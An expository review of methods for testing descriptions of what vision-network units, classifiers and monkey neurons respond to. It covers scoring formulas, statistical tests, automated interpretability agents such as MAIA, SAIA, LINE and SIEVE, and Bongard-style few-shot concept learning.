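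Labelling photographs by hand is expensive, since most of them don't show the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative images more often and corrects for this when calculating the score. This cut the cost about 30-fold compared with choosing images uniformly at random. A statistical method for combining several people's noisy ratings then cut the number of ratings needed about another fivefold.

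### What a passing formula can still miss

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, one of the five formulas that passed, became almost useless for matching a set of units to their known concepts when they added 1 to every activation of those units. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, where 1 is perfect. The change makes no real difference to the network, because the next layer could cancel it out. Correlation was unaffected and was the most accurate formula overall at picking out known concepts (0.88, against 0.76 for *CoSy*'s AUC and 0.70 for MAD). However, most of those concepts belonged to output units, and units deeper inside a network may behave differently.

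A formula cannot distinguish two descriptions that differ only on images missing from the test set. If the set has no picture of a trumpet, all 18 formulas give "dog on a leash" and "dog on a leash, or trumpet" the same score.

### Strict rules and tendencies

The pet detector either activates or doesn't, but real units activate to varying degrees and sometimes fail to respond to a clear example. How much a single counterexample counts against a description depends on what the description claims.

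A strict description must hold for every image, so one counterexample refutes it if the image is a fair test. If the unit doesn't fire for one clearly drawn loose dog, "dog" is false as a strict description, even if the unit fires for 19 others.

A statistical description makes a weaker claim, for example that the unit fires for at least 90% of pictures of dogs. One dog picture that doesn't activate the unit doesn't refute that claim. If the true rate is exactly 90%, there is about a one in three chance that three or more out of 20 independent dog pictures will fail to activate the unit. The chance of six or more failures is only about 1%, so six failures would be good grounds for rejecting the claim.

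Bayes' rule can compare competing descriptions when they are treated as tendencies rather than strict rules. Suppose a unit fires for 90% of the images that fit the correct description and 5% of those that don't. A loose dog that doesn't activate the unit then favours "dog on a leash" over "dog" by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5 to 1, while one that does activate it favours "dog" by 0.90/0.05, or 18 to 1. If three loose dogs fail to activate the unit and a fourth activates it, both descriptions are refuted as strict rules, but as tendencies the evidence favours "dog on a leash" by 9.5³/18, or about 48 to 1.

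With a statistical description such as "tends to fire for dogs", a tester can excuse any number of failures. The tester should therefore state the expected rate before reading the activations, and specify which pictures it applies to, because a unit that fires for 90% of labradors in parks may fire for a much smaller share of dogs in general.

### Thresholds and numbers of images

Precision, recall and IoU all depend on the threshold above which a unit counts as firing, and a bad threshold can give the wrong description the higher score. Suppose again that 1% of images show pets and that 60% of those pets are dogs. The unit responds strongly to all pets, but slightly more to dogs. If the tester counts only the top 0.5% of activations as firing, every image above the threshold shows a dog. "Dog" then has an IoU of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and "pet" has an IoU of only 0.5. If the tester counts the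 top 1% instead, "pet" has an IoU of 1 and "dog" has an IoU of 0.6.

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the threshold for each formula by trying several on a small set of units held out from the main test. They had trouble finding one value that worked well for all units, and formulas that use the activations directly did somewhat better. A tester who uses a threshold should repeat the calculation at two or three other thresholds. If the winner changes, the unit probably responds to both categories to different degrees, and the description should include this.

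The number of images also matters. LINE generates five pictures per description and *CoSy* generates 50. If the unit fires for 90% of such pictures, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.13 with five independent pictures and 0.04 with 50. Even 50 successes in a row can't rule out rare exceptions.

Pictures from one prompt aren't fully independent, though. In *CoSy*, generated close-ups of an object resembled one another more than they resembled photographs of it (average CLIP similarity of 0.89 and 0.72). If the responses to any two pictures have a correlation of ρ, then n pictures carry as much information about the average response as

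n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.2, 50 pictures are worth fewer than five. *CoSy* also repeated the generation with ten random seeds for each of six classes, and the AUC barely changed. This shows that the score is repeatable, but lowering ρ takes more varied prompts, not more seeds.

### Testing edited pairs

With edited photographs, the tester can do without both the threshold and the control set, because each photograph is compared with its own edited copies. For each photograph, let e be the drop in activation after removing the leash minus the drop after a control edit. If s is the standard deviation of e over n photographs, the usual test statistic is

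t = (mean of e) / (s/√n)

With ten photographs, a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2, t is 8.7, far more than chance would produce. A simpler test is to count the photographs in which removing the leash had the larger effect. If the leash didn't matter, each edit would be equally likely to have the larger effect. The chance that removing the leash had the larger effect in all ten photographs would then be 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it did in at least nine would be about 1%, so the tendency is well supported even with one exception.

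Zaigrajew and colleagues edited photographs to check some of LINE's labels. When they removed a volcano or a steam train from one, the activation of the unit with that label fell almost to zero. In other cases the edit failed to remove the object or left visible damage, so they couldn't tell whether the label or the edit was at fault.

Like AUC, removing the named object can miss a label that is too narrow. If a pet detector is labeled "dog", editing the dog out of a photograph will stop the unit from firing, and the label will look right. Replacing the dog with a cat would reveal the mistake, because the unit would keep firing.

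### Fresh probes after a revision

When a probe contradicts a description, the tester usually rewrites the description to fit. That probe can't then count as evidence for the new version, which was written to agree with it. Similarly, Oikarinen and colleagues argue that the dataset images used to score a description should not include those used to write it.

Trying many descriptions on the same images makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 wrong descriptions each have an even chance of predicting any one response correctly, independently of one another. The chance that a particular one gets at least nine out of ten probes right is about 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 19%. A tester who reports only the best-scoring description will seem to have found an accurate one.

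The safest approach is to set some probes aside at the start and leave their activations unread until the description is final. If the results lead to another revision, those probes are used up too, and the tester has to make more. These should have new prompts, not just new seeds.

The fresh set should also test what the revision added. If the tester changed "dog" to "pet" because the unit fired for cats, more images of cats would only confirm that response. Images of rabbits, hamsters and goldfish would show whether the unit fires for pets in general, and images of wolves and wildcats would show whether it also fires for wild animals that look like pets.

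## Systems that test descriptions of neurons and classifiers

New probe images are unlikely to reveal that a description is too narrow unless they include near misses, which are images that fall just outside the description. For "dog on a leash", a near miss could be an image of a dog without a leash.

Researchers have built several programs that propose a description, make images and score the responses with little or no human help. They include MAIA (Rott Shaham and colleagues), SAIA (Li and colleagues) and LINE (Zaigrajew and colleagues). *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar program called SIEVE, and *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to neurons in monkeys' brains. The table shows which images each system makes to test a description and what happens if the description fails.

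| System | Images that fit the description | Images that don't fit it | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | Yes | If the agent thinks of them | The agent decides |
| SAIA | Ten | Ten near misses | Another round of experiments |
| LINE | Five | None | The description stays on a list with a low score |
| SIEVE | Yes | None | The program discards the description |
| Monkey neurons | Yes | Only images for a second description, of what suppresses the neuron | No revision |

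### MAIA

MAIA (2024) was an early attempt to automate the whole procedure, and its parts are now several generations old. It runs on GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, which writes short Python programs and reads their results. The programs can call five kinds of tool:

- find the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, with the responsible regions highlighted
- generate pictures from prompts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5
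- edit pictures, using InstructPix2Pix
- describe pictures, or summarise what several have in common
- record results for later experiments

MAIA generates descriptions and summaries by calling a separate copy of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. This is a precaution against confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief.

One of MAIA's tasks was to find units that had learned a dog's breed rather than its surroundings. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a network on pictures of labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds in which each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. They then asked MAIA to sort 50 units from the last layer into "selective" and "spurious". A run goes roughly like this:

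1. MAIA retrieves the images that activate the unit most. Suppose they all show corgis on beaches.
2. Because the background is always the same, MAIA suspects that the unit may respond to beaches.
3. It generates all four breeds in several settings, such as beach, desert, jungle and snow, and reads the activations.
4. If the unit responds only to corgis, and does so in every setting, MAIA calls it selective. If it also responds to a bulldog on a beach, or stays silent for a corgi in snow, MAIA calls it spurious.

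The test searches for counterexamples using pictures that combine different dog breeds with different backgrounds, so the descriptions "corgi", "beach" and "corgi on a beach" lead to different predictions. The instructions also tell MAIA to choose "spurious" when in doubt.

MAIA kept 22 of the 50 units. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those units and tested it on pictures with the breeds' backgrounds swapped.

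| Units used | Accuracy on swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|
| The original network, all 512 units | 73.1% |
| All 50 candidates | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50, chosen at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The same statistical method reached 86.5% with 22 units when given pictures that paired breeds and backgrounds evenly, which MAIA never saw. The experiment covers one network and one artificial dataset, and it doesn't check the individual verdicts. But MAIA's 22 units would be unlikely to have done so well if most of the verdicts had been wrong.

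### Why MAIA often confirms

MAIA's instructions for its main task, describing units, are different. MAIA must look for the concepts that "maximally activate" the unit, and update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in previous experiments. Suppose a unit returns 5.0 for leashed dogs and 4.8 for loose ones, and MAIA's hypothesis is "dog on a leash". A loose dog is a clear counterexample, but an agent that followed the rule literally would keep its hypothesis, because 4.8 is not higher than 5.0. The instructions for sorting units contain the same rule, but they also require MAIA to check other breeds and settings before calling a unit selective.

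Rott Shaham and colleagues show one run that went wrong in a related way. MAIA generated a single underwater picture that activated the unit more than any of the ImageNet photographs. It then stopped experimenting and gave a description specific to that picture. They warn that MAIA needs human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from small samples, and that failing to find a problem doesn't show that there isn't one.

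The tools caused errors too. InstructPix2Pix had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion often gave an attribute to the wrong object. Some of the resulting images led MAIA to write wrong descriptions.

### How well MAIA's descriptions predict activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested descriptions of 100 units in each of three networks. For a quarter of the units, eight interpretability researchers also wrote descriptions, using the same tools as MAIA. The researchers typically needed seven rounds of experiments per unit, and as many as 39 for the hardest.

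The test begins with three descriptions of one unit, from MAIA, MILAN and a human expert. For each description, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for neutral pictures. For "intricate masks", the first group includes "a Venetian mask" and the second includes "a red bus". Another copy of GPT-4 then matches each description with the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst, out of all 42, regardless of which description they were written for. The table gives the average activations for the resulting pictures.

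| Source of the description | ResNet-152, positive | ResNet-152, neutral | CLIP, positive | CLIP, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 | 1.42 | 2.79 | 1.74 |
| MAIA | 3.50 | 1.33 | 3.41 | 1.75 |
| Human experts | 4.15 | 1.34 | 3.29 | 1.89 |

On average across layers, MAIA did better than MILAN in both networks and slightly better than the experts on CLIP, but the results varied widely between layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, MAIA's positive pictures averaged 7.10 and its neutral ones 1.74. In the first block of CLIP, the averages were 2.10 and 2.07, so the descriptions predicted almost nothing there.

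A description that is too broad or too narrow can easily pass this test. Suppose that a unit fires only for leashed dogs, and that MILAN offers "dog" and MAIA "dog on a leash". The prompts that fit "dog" best may include the leashed dogs written for MAIA's description, which activate the unit, while the prompts that fit it worst are things like the red bus, which don't. "Dog" could then score as well as the correct description. If the unit instead fired for all dogs, "dog on a leash" would benefit in the same way, because images like the red bus don't test whether it is too narrow.

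The artificial neurons with known behaviour allow a more direct check. Rott Shaham and colleagues built them from software that finds and outlines named objects. They give the total as 85, although their list contains 88:

| Kind | Number listed | Example | When it activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept | 45 | "stripes" | Stripes are in the picture |
| Either-or | 24 | "dog or instrument" | Either one is in the picture |
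| Conditional | 19 | "dog, given a leash" | A dog is in the picture and so is a leash |

Human judges saw the correct label and two competing descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' to MILAN's in 83%. These rates combine all three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how often MAIA found both concepts when a neuron responded to either of two. The preferred description can also be incomplete, since a judge can choose "dog" over "furry texture" when the correct label is "dog or instrument".

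Removing either the ImageNet photographs or the image generator made MAIA's descriptions less accurate. A better generator mostly helped. When DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion, the average activation for positive pictures rose from 3.56 to 4.64 in ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 in CLIP, but fell slightly in DINO, the third network, from 1.98 to 1.88.

OpenMAIA (2025), a later version of MAIA, uses open-source models. Zaigrajew and colleagues criticise both systems as complex and themselves hard to interpret.

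### SAIA

SAIA (2025) adds a compulsory test to MAIA's design and has a slightly different task. Given a classifier for a known object, such as a teddy bear, it looks for other attributes that raise or lower the classifier's score. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet first experiments much as MAIA does, then settles on a description such as "teddy bears in educational settings".

A separate language model then uses the description to write 20 prompts, ten for pictures that should score high, with teddy bears in educational settings, and ten for pictures that should score low, with teddy bears somewhere else. FLUX.1-dev generates the pictures, and the program compares the two average scores. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, SAIA accepts the description and stops.

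If the difference is too small, the agent receives both sets of pictures with their prompts and scores, along with the ten real photographs that scored highest. The instructions attribute the failed description to "a fellow scientist", which may make the agent more likely to criticise it. The agent then forms new hypotheses and runs another round of experiments. In the teddy-bear run, it noticed that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whether or not they were set in a classroom. Most runs end after two to four rounds. If a run reaches ten rounds, SAIA stops and returns the description that did best. Ten rounds cost about $3.

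SAIA searches for counterexamples with its low-scoring set, in which every picture shows the object without the attribute. A description that is too narrow should therefore fail. If a dog classifier responds to all dogs and SAIA proposes "dogs on leashes", the ten pictures of dogs without leashes will score as high as the pictures of dogs on leashes.

SAIA bases its near misses on the description being tested, not on rival descriptions. Pictures of teddy bears outside schools tend to lack children, desks and bookshelves as well as the school, so a classifier that responds to children could pass the test for "educational settings". SAIA found the mistake because some of its pictures happened to show children without a school or a school without children. A tester that had already listed "teddy bear with a child" as a rival would have requested pictures of a teddy bear in an empty classroom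 and of one with a child at home.

Comparing averages can also hide exceptions. If the high set averages 0.9, and five of the ten items in the low set score 0.9 while the other five score 0.1, the low set averages 0.5. That difference could pass, depending on the threshold, even though half of the predictions for the low set were wrong.

### The 130 models

To measure SAIA's accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with known biases, such as a bird detector that gives higher scores to birds on beaches. One program checks the image for a bird, and if there is none, the detector returns a low random score. If there is a bird, a second program checks for a beach. The detector returns the full score if there is a beach and a reduced score otherwise.

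A setting called α controls the reduction, but the paper defines it inconsistently. In the main text, α multiplies the score, so 0.9 would be a mild reduction, but in the experiments 0.9 represents strong reliance on the attribute and 0.5 weaker reliance. An appendix labels α = 1 "no discount", but then reports that accuracy collapses once α exceeds 0.5. Most of this makes sense if α is the share of the score that the model removes, so that 0.9 leaves a tenth of it.

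Li and colleagues scored each description by generating ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, then counting how many scored as predicted. SAIA's results generally improved from round to round at both values of α. Its final results were better than those of three other methods: a MILAN-style description of the top images, a MAIA-style agent, and the best of ten MAIA-style agents working separately.

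The comparison with ten agents is the most informative because Li and colleagues chose the best of the ten by the same score, so SAIA's lead can't come only from having more attempts. Seeing which predictions had failed seems to have helped. But the score favours SAIA because it closely resembles the test that SAIA must pass before it stops. When GPT-4 instead compared the descriptions with the correct ones, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

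SAIA did worse on preferences that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. Li and colleagues suggest that biases in the language model limit which hypotheses it generates. SAIA also did worse when either of two attributes was enough for a model to respond than when both were required.

The image generator can hide an attribute's effect by always including the attribute. FLUX draws a man almost every time the prompt is "a person wearing a tie", so a tie detector that scores men higher gives high scores to nearly all the pictures, and nothing suggests that sex matters. Li and colleagues varied the proportion of men by replacing "a person" with "a man" in anywhere from none to all of the prompts, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the detector's bias every time, but needed more rounds when the pictures showed mostly men.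 In another experiment, they blanked half of the prompts so that the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials, and often responded by editing a real photograph instead.

### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA found that CLIP relies on classrooms and YOLOv8 on crosswalks. It also found that CLIP recognises scientists partly by traditional laboratory settings, and that YOLOv8 detects cyclists better from behind or at a 45-degree angle. Li and colleagues then chose real photographs with and without each attribute to test whether the findings held outside generated images.

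| Model and object | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All five differences have the expected sign in both kinds of image, but their sizes change a lot. For wine glasses, the difference shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01, which could easily be chance if there were only a few photographs. For pedestrians, it doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of that increase may not come from crosswalks, because people in photographs without one may also be farther away or partly hidden. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would show how much of the difference it causes.

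### LINE

LINE (2026) is much simpler than MAIA or SAIA. It keeps a list of descriptions with the unit's average activation for each, starting with ten ImageNet class names: the five that activate the unit most and five random ones. In each of ten rounds, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a new description similar to the top entries, and Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of it. A final step adds a description of what the three best entries share. LINE then returns the description with the highest average activation.

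LINE never tries a near miss, and its rule for choosing the winner favours narrow descriptions. Suppose that a description covers two kinds of image, A and B, and that a share w of the generated pictures show A. Then

mean(description) = w × mean(A) + (1 − w) × mean(B)

The mean activation for a label that covers two concepts lies between the means for those concepts, so it can't exceed the higher one. If a unit returns 5.0 for dogs and 4.8 for cats, it averages 4.9 for "pet" when half of the pictures show each. LINE would answer "dog", even with "cat" just below it on the scoreboard at 4.8. It has no step that treats the high score for cats as a counterexample to "dog".

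This may be why the final step rarely produces the winning description. For the unit that LINE labelled "weightlifting", the step proposed "table-based exercise" to cover the top entries, but it scored lower. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness when a unit responds to several unrelated things, because LINE may explore only one of them. Using several scoreboard entries as a joint description improved the results.

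The search finds descriptions that a fixed list would miss. The language model wrote the winning description for 25% of units on average, and the rest came from the ImageNet names. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the number of rounds to 20, the best scores rose quickly for about five rounds and steadily until the fifteenth. But poor initial class names can mislead the search. For one unit that responded to graduation gowns, none of the initial names was related, and LINE never found the concept.

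On the *CoSy* benchmark, LINE had the highest AUC for all six networks. The table also gives the correlations between activations and SigLIP's ratings of the photographs.

| Network (training photographs) | LINE, AUC | Best competitor, AUC | LINE, correlation | Best competitor, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| ResNet18 (Places365) | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.051 | 0.064 |
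| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| DINOv3 (LVD-1689M) | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.032 | 0.024 |

LINE's lead is much less consistent on the correlations, where Describe-and-Dissect beat it on both Places365 networks. This is to be expected, because LINE searches for high activations on generated pictures, which *CoSy* also rewards. Some of the lead on *CoSy* must also come from descriptions that suit Stable Diffusion XL, because switching LINE to FLUX lowered its *CoSy* scores but not its correlations.

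The object-removal test uses real photographs, so it doesn't depend on this match. It could have refuted LINE's descriptions if the units had kept firing after the objects were removed. Instead, activation dropped almost completely for the units labeled "volcano" and "steam train", and by less for the unit labeled "barometer".

### SIEVE

SIEVE (2026) can reject a description outright. It first drops units without a clear preference, which it defines as a 99th-percentile activation at least ten times the median. For each remaining unit, it takes the top 20 images, crops them to the region that activates the unit most, and groups the crops by visual similarity. It then uses CLIP to pick two descriptions for each group from a fixed list.

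In the verification step, Stable Diffusion generates pictures of each description. SIEVE then calculates the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit in ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so SIEVE rejected the beard description.

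SIEVE catches descriptions that are wrong or too broad, but not those that are too narrow. The curly-coat unit might also fire for curly human hair or a wool carpet, and SIEVE generates no images that could reveal this.

Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.3% for SIEVE on ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the competing methods. They describe this as about 1.5 times the previous best. However, SIEVE discards every description whose rate is below the average for all its descriptions, then averages the rest. If four descriptions had rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 10%, their average would be 55%. Discarding the last two would raise it to 85% without improving any description.

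The paper doesn't state whether the competing methods' averages exclude weak descriptions in the same way. Without the verification step, SIEVE's own average was 72.9%, so 13 of the 28 percentage points by which it leads CLIP-Dissect come from discarding weak descriptions. A fairer comparison would also report how many units are left with no description. A method that reliably describes 30% of units may be useful, but not for the same purposes as one that describes them all.

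Ji and colleagues also tried a network trained on satellite images, which Stable Diffusion draws poorly. SIEVE averaged 75.5% on this network, compared with 84.4% on a similar one trained on ordinary scenes. CLIP-Dissect's average fell further, from 56.9% to 43.2%. SIEVE probably discarded some correct descriptions because the generated pictures didn't look like satellite images.

In a separate experiment, they switched off a ResNet-50 unit that responds mostly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives. This is evidence that the network uses the unit to recognise cats, and pictures alone can't provide such evidence.

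### Neurons in the monkey visual cortex

Lad and colleagues used a similar procedure on 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to more complex shapes, colours and textures. Measuring each neuron's response to a million pictures would take far too long, so they used a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings from monkeys to predict those responses.

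The twin first ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by how strongly each should activate a given neuron. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for the top 15 and the bottom 15, then used the captions to write one description of what activates the neuron and another of what suppresses it. Gemini then turned each description into prompts, Imagen 4.0 generated pictures from them, and the twin predicted the neuron's responses to the pictures.

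| Pictures | Result that counts as success | Share of V4 neurons | Share of V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the activating description | Above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images | 96.1% | Over 96% |
| From the suppressing description | Below the 5th percentile | 97.6% | 56% |

Random photographs passed the 95th percentile for only about 10% of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that the result for suppression in V1 may be weak because what suppresses these neurons is too fine-grained to put into words.

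The procedure uses pictures from each description to try to confirm that description, but it doesn't test the limits of the activating one. If a V4 neuron's activating description is "orange curved stripes", a picture from the suppressing description won't show whether the neuron also responds to red curves or straight orange stripes. Lad and colleagues also wrote each description in a single attempt and didn't revise it after the test.

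Another reason for caution is that the twin was used both to select the photographs behind each description and to evaluate the pictures generated from that description. If the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron responds strongly to orange, the description will mention orange, the pictures will be orange, and the twin will predict a strong response to them. Only new recordings from the monkeys could reveal this kind of error.

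Lad and colleagues also shifted, resized and rotated the pictures to match each neuron's preferred position, scale and orientation. A neuron in V1 or V4 responds to only a small part of what the monkey sees, so a correctly drawn stripe in the wrong place would have no effect. Some adjustment of this kind is necessary, but how the tester chooses the version to score matters a great deal.

If the tester tries many versions of a picture and keeps the one with the strongest response, a high score becomes easier to reach by luck. A random version of an irrelevant picture has a 5% chance of passing the 95th percentile. With k independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is

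1 − 0.95ᵏ

This is 40% for ten versions and 92% for 50. Neighbouring versions of a picture look alike, so the true figures would be lower, but still well above 5%. Random photographs are therefore a fair comparison only if they go through the same selection.

Keeping only the best version also discards evidence about the description. Suppose a neuron responds to an orange stripe at only one angle. The best version passes, so "orange stripe" appears to be correct, although most orange stripes don't activate the neuron. The discarded versions would have shown that the description needs to specify an angle.

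A safer method is to use one set of pictures to find each neuron's preferred position, scale and orientation, and to settle on those values before the test. The tester can then apply them equally to the pictures that fit the description, the near misses and the random photographs. Testing a few other positions and angles, and reporting those responses separately, would show how well the description holds when position and angle change.

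## Testing concepts learned from a few examples

A neuron's exemplars all activate it, but a person or program learning a concept from labelled examples usually also sees images that don't fit the concept. These negative examples can rule out rival descriptions before anyone makes a probe, and carefully chosen ones rule out more.

### Bongard problems

The classic version of the task comes from Mikhail Bongard's 1970 book *Pattern Recognition*. Each problem shows six drawings that follow a rule and six that break it, and the solver has to put the rule into words. In one problem, the shapes on one side have smooth borders and those on the other don't. Any rule that separates the two sides is a solution, so a problem can have several, as Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues point out in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026). They cite an earlier study in which people solved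 an average of 47 out of 99 problems.

Later collections replaced the drawings with photographs and then with generated pictures. The figures come from Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Bongard-RWR+*.

| Collection | Images | Problems | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems and additions | Black-and-white drawings | 394 | 388 |
| Bongard-LOGO | Drawings made by a program | 12,000 | 627 |
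| Bongard HOI | Photographs of people interacting with objects | 53,000 | 242 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | Photographs from web searches | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Bongard-RWR | Real images chosen by hand to show abstract rules | 60 | 55 |
| Bongard-RWR+ | Generated pictures of the same kind of rule | 5,400 | 49 |

Suppose six positive examples show dogs on leashes and the six negatives are random photographs. If 1% of photographs show dogs and 70% of those dogs are loose, there is a 4% chance that the negatives include a loose dog. The examples therefore rarely rule out either "dog" or "leash" as the description.

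In *Bongard-OpenWorld* (2023), Wu, Ma and colleagues chose negatives to keep programs from succeeding by recognizing only part of a concept. For the concept "animals are running", for example, a program given random negatives could sort new images correctly by looking for animals and ignoring whether they run. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each concept into ten sentences that only partly overlapped with it, and annotators searched the web for photographs matching those sentences. They also added distracting objects to the positives, so that the six positives would have less in common by accident. The best program they tried sorted 64% of new images correctly, compared with 91% for people and 50% for guessing.

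For the leashed dogs, a loose dog would rule out "dog", a leash on a hook would rule out "leash", a goat on a leash would rule out "animal on a leash", and an empty pavement would rule out "pavement". That leaves room for two more negatives. If they show a trumpet and a cupcake, "dog on a leash, or bicycle" still fits all twelve images, because no negative shows a bicycle.

Negative images also can't rule out a description that is too narrow. For example, only a positive image with a slack leash can rule out "dog on a taut leash".

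### Stating a rule and applying it

Some programs describe the concept they have learned in words. In an early example, *Learning with Latent Language* (2018), Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine had a program search for a description that labelled the examples correctly, then use it to classify new images. The description helps to determine the answer, but a trained network interprets the description and might treat any thin diagonal line as a leash.

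Vision-language models can attempt the same task without special training. A person shows the model the twelve images and asks for the rule, or asks which side a new image belongs on. The model's placement of a new image doesn't have to follow from the rule it gives. Langenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model whose stated rule separates spirals from other shapes but which relies on some other cue.

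In tests by Pawlonka and colleagues, the model InternVL2.5 picked the correct rule from 16 options in 57% of problems, where guessing would give 6%. But it put new images on the correct side only 50% of the time, no better than chance, so its success at picking rules was a poor guide to how well it could apply them. The wrong options came from other problems, so a rough impression of the images may have been enough to eliminate many of them.

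When Langenfeld and colleagues gave models the correct rule along with ten labelled images, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83.5% of the remaining images correctly and GPT-4o classified 77.5% correctly. A learner that contradicts its stated rule may therefore be using a different rule or misreading the picture.

Several probes of the same kind help to tell these apart. Suppose a learner states the rule "dog on a leash" and misreads 16.5% of pictures at random. It then has about a 1.5% chance of accepting five or more of ten pictures of loose dogs. If it accepts eight, it is almost certainly not applying the rule it stated, unless all ten pictures share a fault, such as a strap that looks like a leash.

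Langenfeld and colleagues reduce the problem by having a language model turn the rule into a short program that classifies the images. To tell "elongated" from "compact", the program needs a numerical cutoff, so they search for the value that works best on the labelled images. If no program classifies at least 90% of those images correctly, they go back to asking the model. The combination classified 86.5% of images correctly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and solved 51 problems from scratch, compared with 44 for the model alone.

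When a program classifies the images, its code is the rule being used. The program may still differ from the English sentence, since ten images leave a range of possible cutoffs. This approach also suits geometry better than photographs, because nobody can write "dog on a leash" as a short formula over pixels. To test a rule like that, the tester has to show the learner pictures and see how it classifies them.

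### Asking the learner and asking the person

A generated image of a loose dog can test "dog on a leash" as a description of either the learner's concept or the concept the person had in mind. In both cases, if the description is correct, the image should not fit the concept.

| Learner's answer | Person's answer | Result for "dog on a leash" |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It survives as a description of both concepts |
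| No | Yes | It may describe the learner's concept, but not the person's |
| Yes | No | It may describe the person's concept, but not the learner's |
| Yes | Yes | It describes neither, although the learner and the person agree |

A tester who only checks whether the learner agrees with the person will miss the last case, where only the description needs correcting. In the two middle rows, the person can add the picture to the examples with the correct label and let the learner try again.

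To find the learner's rule, the tester should show the learner each probe in a new conversation that contains only the original examples. If the conversation also contains the rule the learner stated, the learner may follow that rule only because it is written there. The tester should not add earlier probes to the examples until the test is over, since each added example can change the learner's concept.

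A short search found no study that uses a text-to-image model to identify the rule behind a few-shot concept, whether the learner's or the person's. Several studies address part of this problem.

Stracke, Bauer and colleagues have the learner draw its concept in *Show Me Examples* (2026). The model receives a set of images that share a concept, plus a query image, and has to generate new pictures that keep only the relevant part of the query. For the same query, a set of vehicles should bring out the vehicle and a set of animals the animal. Their own model uses the set to choose directions d₁ to dₖ in a space of image features. It then keeps the part of the query's features e that lies along them,

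Σ ⟨e, dᵢ⟩ dᵢ

and an image generator draws pictures from the result.

Existing image models often failed this task. One kept drawing the dog from the query whichever set of example images it received. This looked like success with one set, and only testing with a second set showed that its drawings didn't depend on the examples. Changing the set while keeping the query fixed works like a discriminating probe. But the drawings only show what the learner includes in a concept, so the tester would still have to ask whether a loose dog fits the concept.

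Generated counterexamples can also be used for training. *Causality-aligned Prompt Learning via Diffusion-based Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes a method that uses them to make vision-language models more accurate, especially on unseen classes. The method in *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) finds existing images that differ in particular attributes and adds them to the learner's examples. Better examples may well produce a better concept, but higher accuracy doesn't show what that concept is.

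### Finding out what a person means

The closest study of people's concepts, *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025), uses existing images. It describes a system for concepts with disputed boundaries, such as "healthy food". The system first suggests narrower categories, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and the person decides which ones count. It then looks for borderline images, such as a salad with a creamy sauce. The person labels each image and can explain the answer, perhaps saying that a light drizzle is acceptable but this much cream is not. A language model proposes new definitions, and the system keeps the one that best matches all the labels so far.

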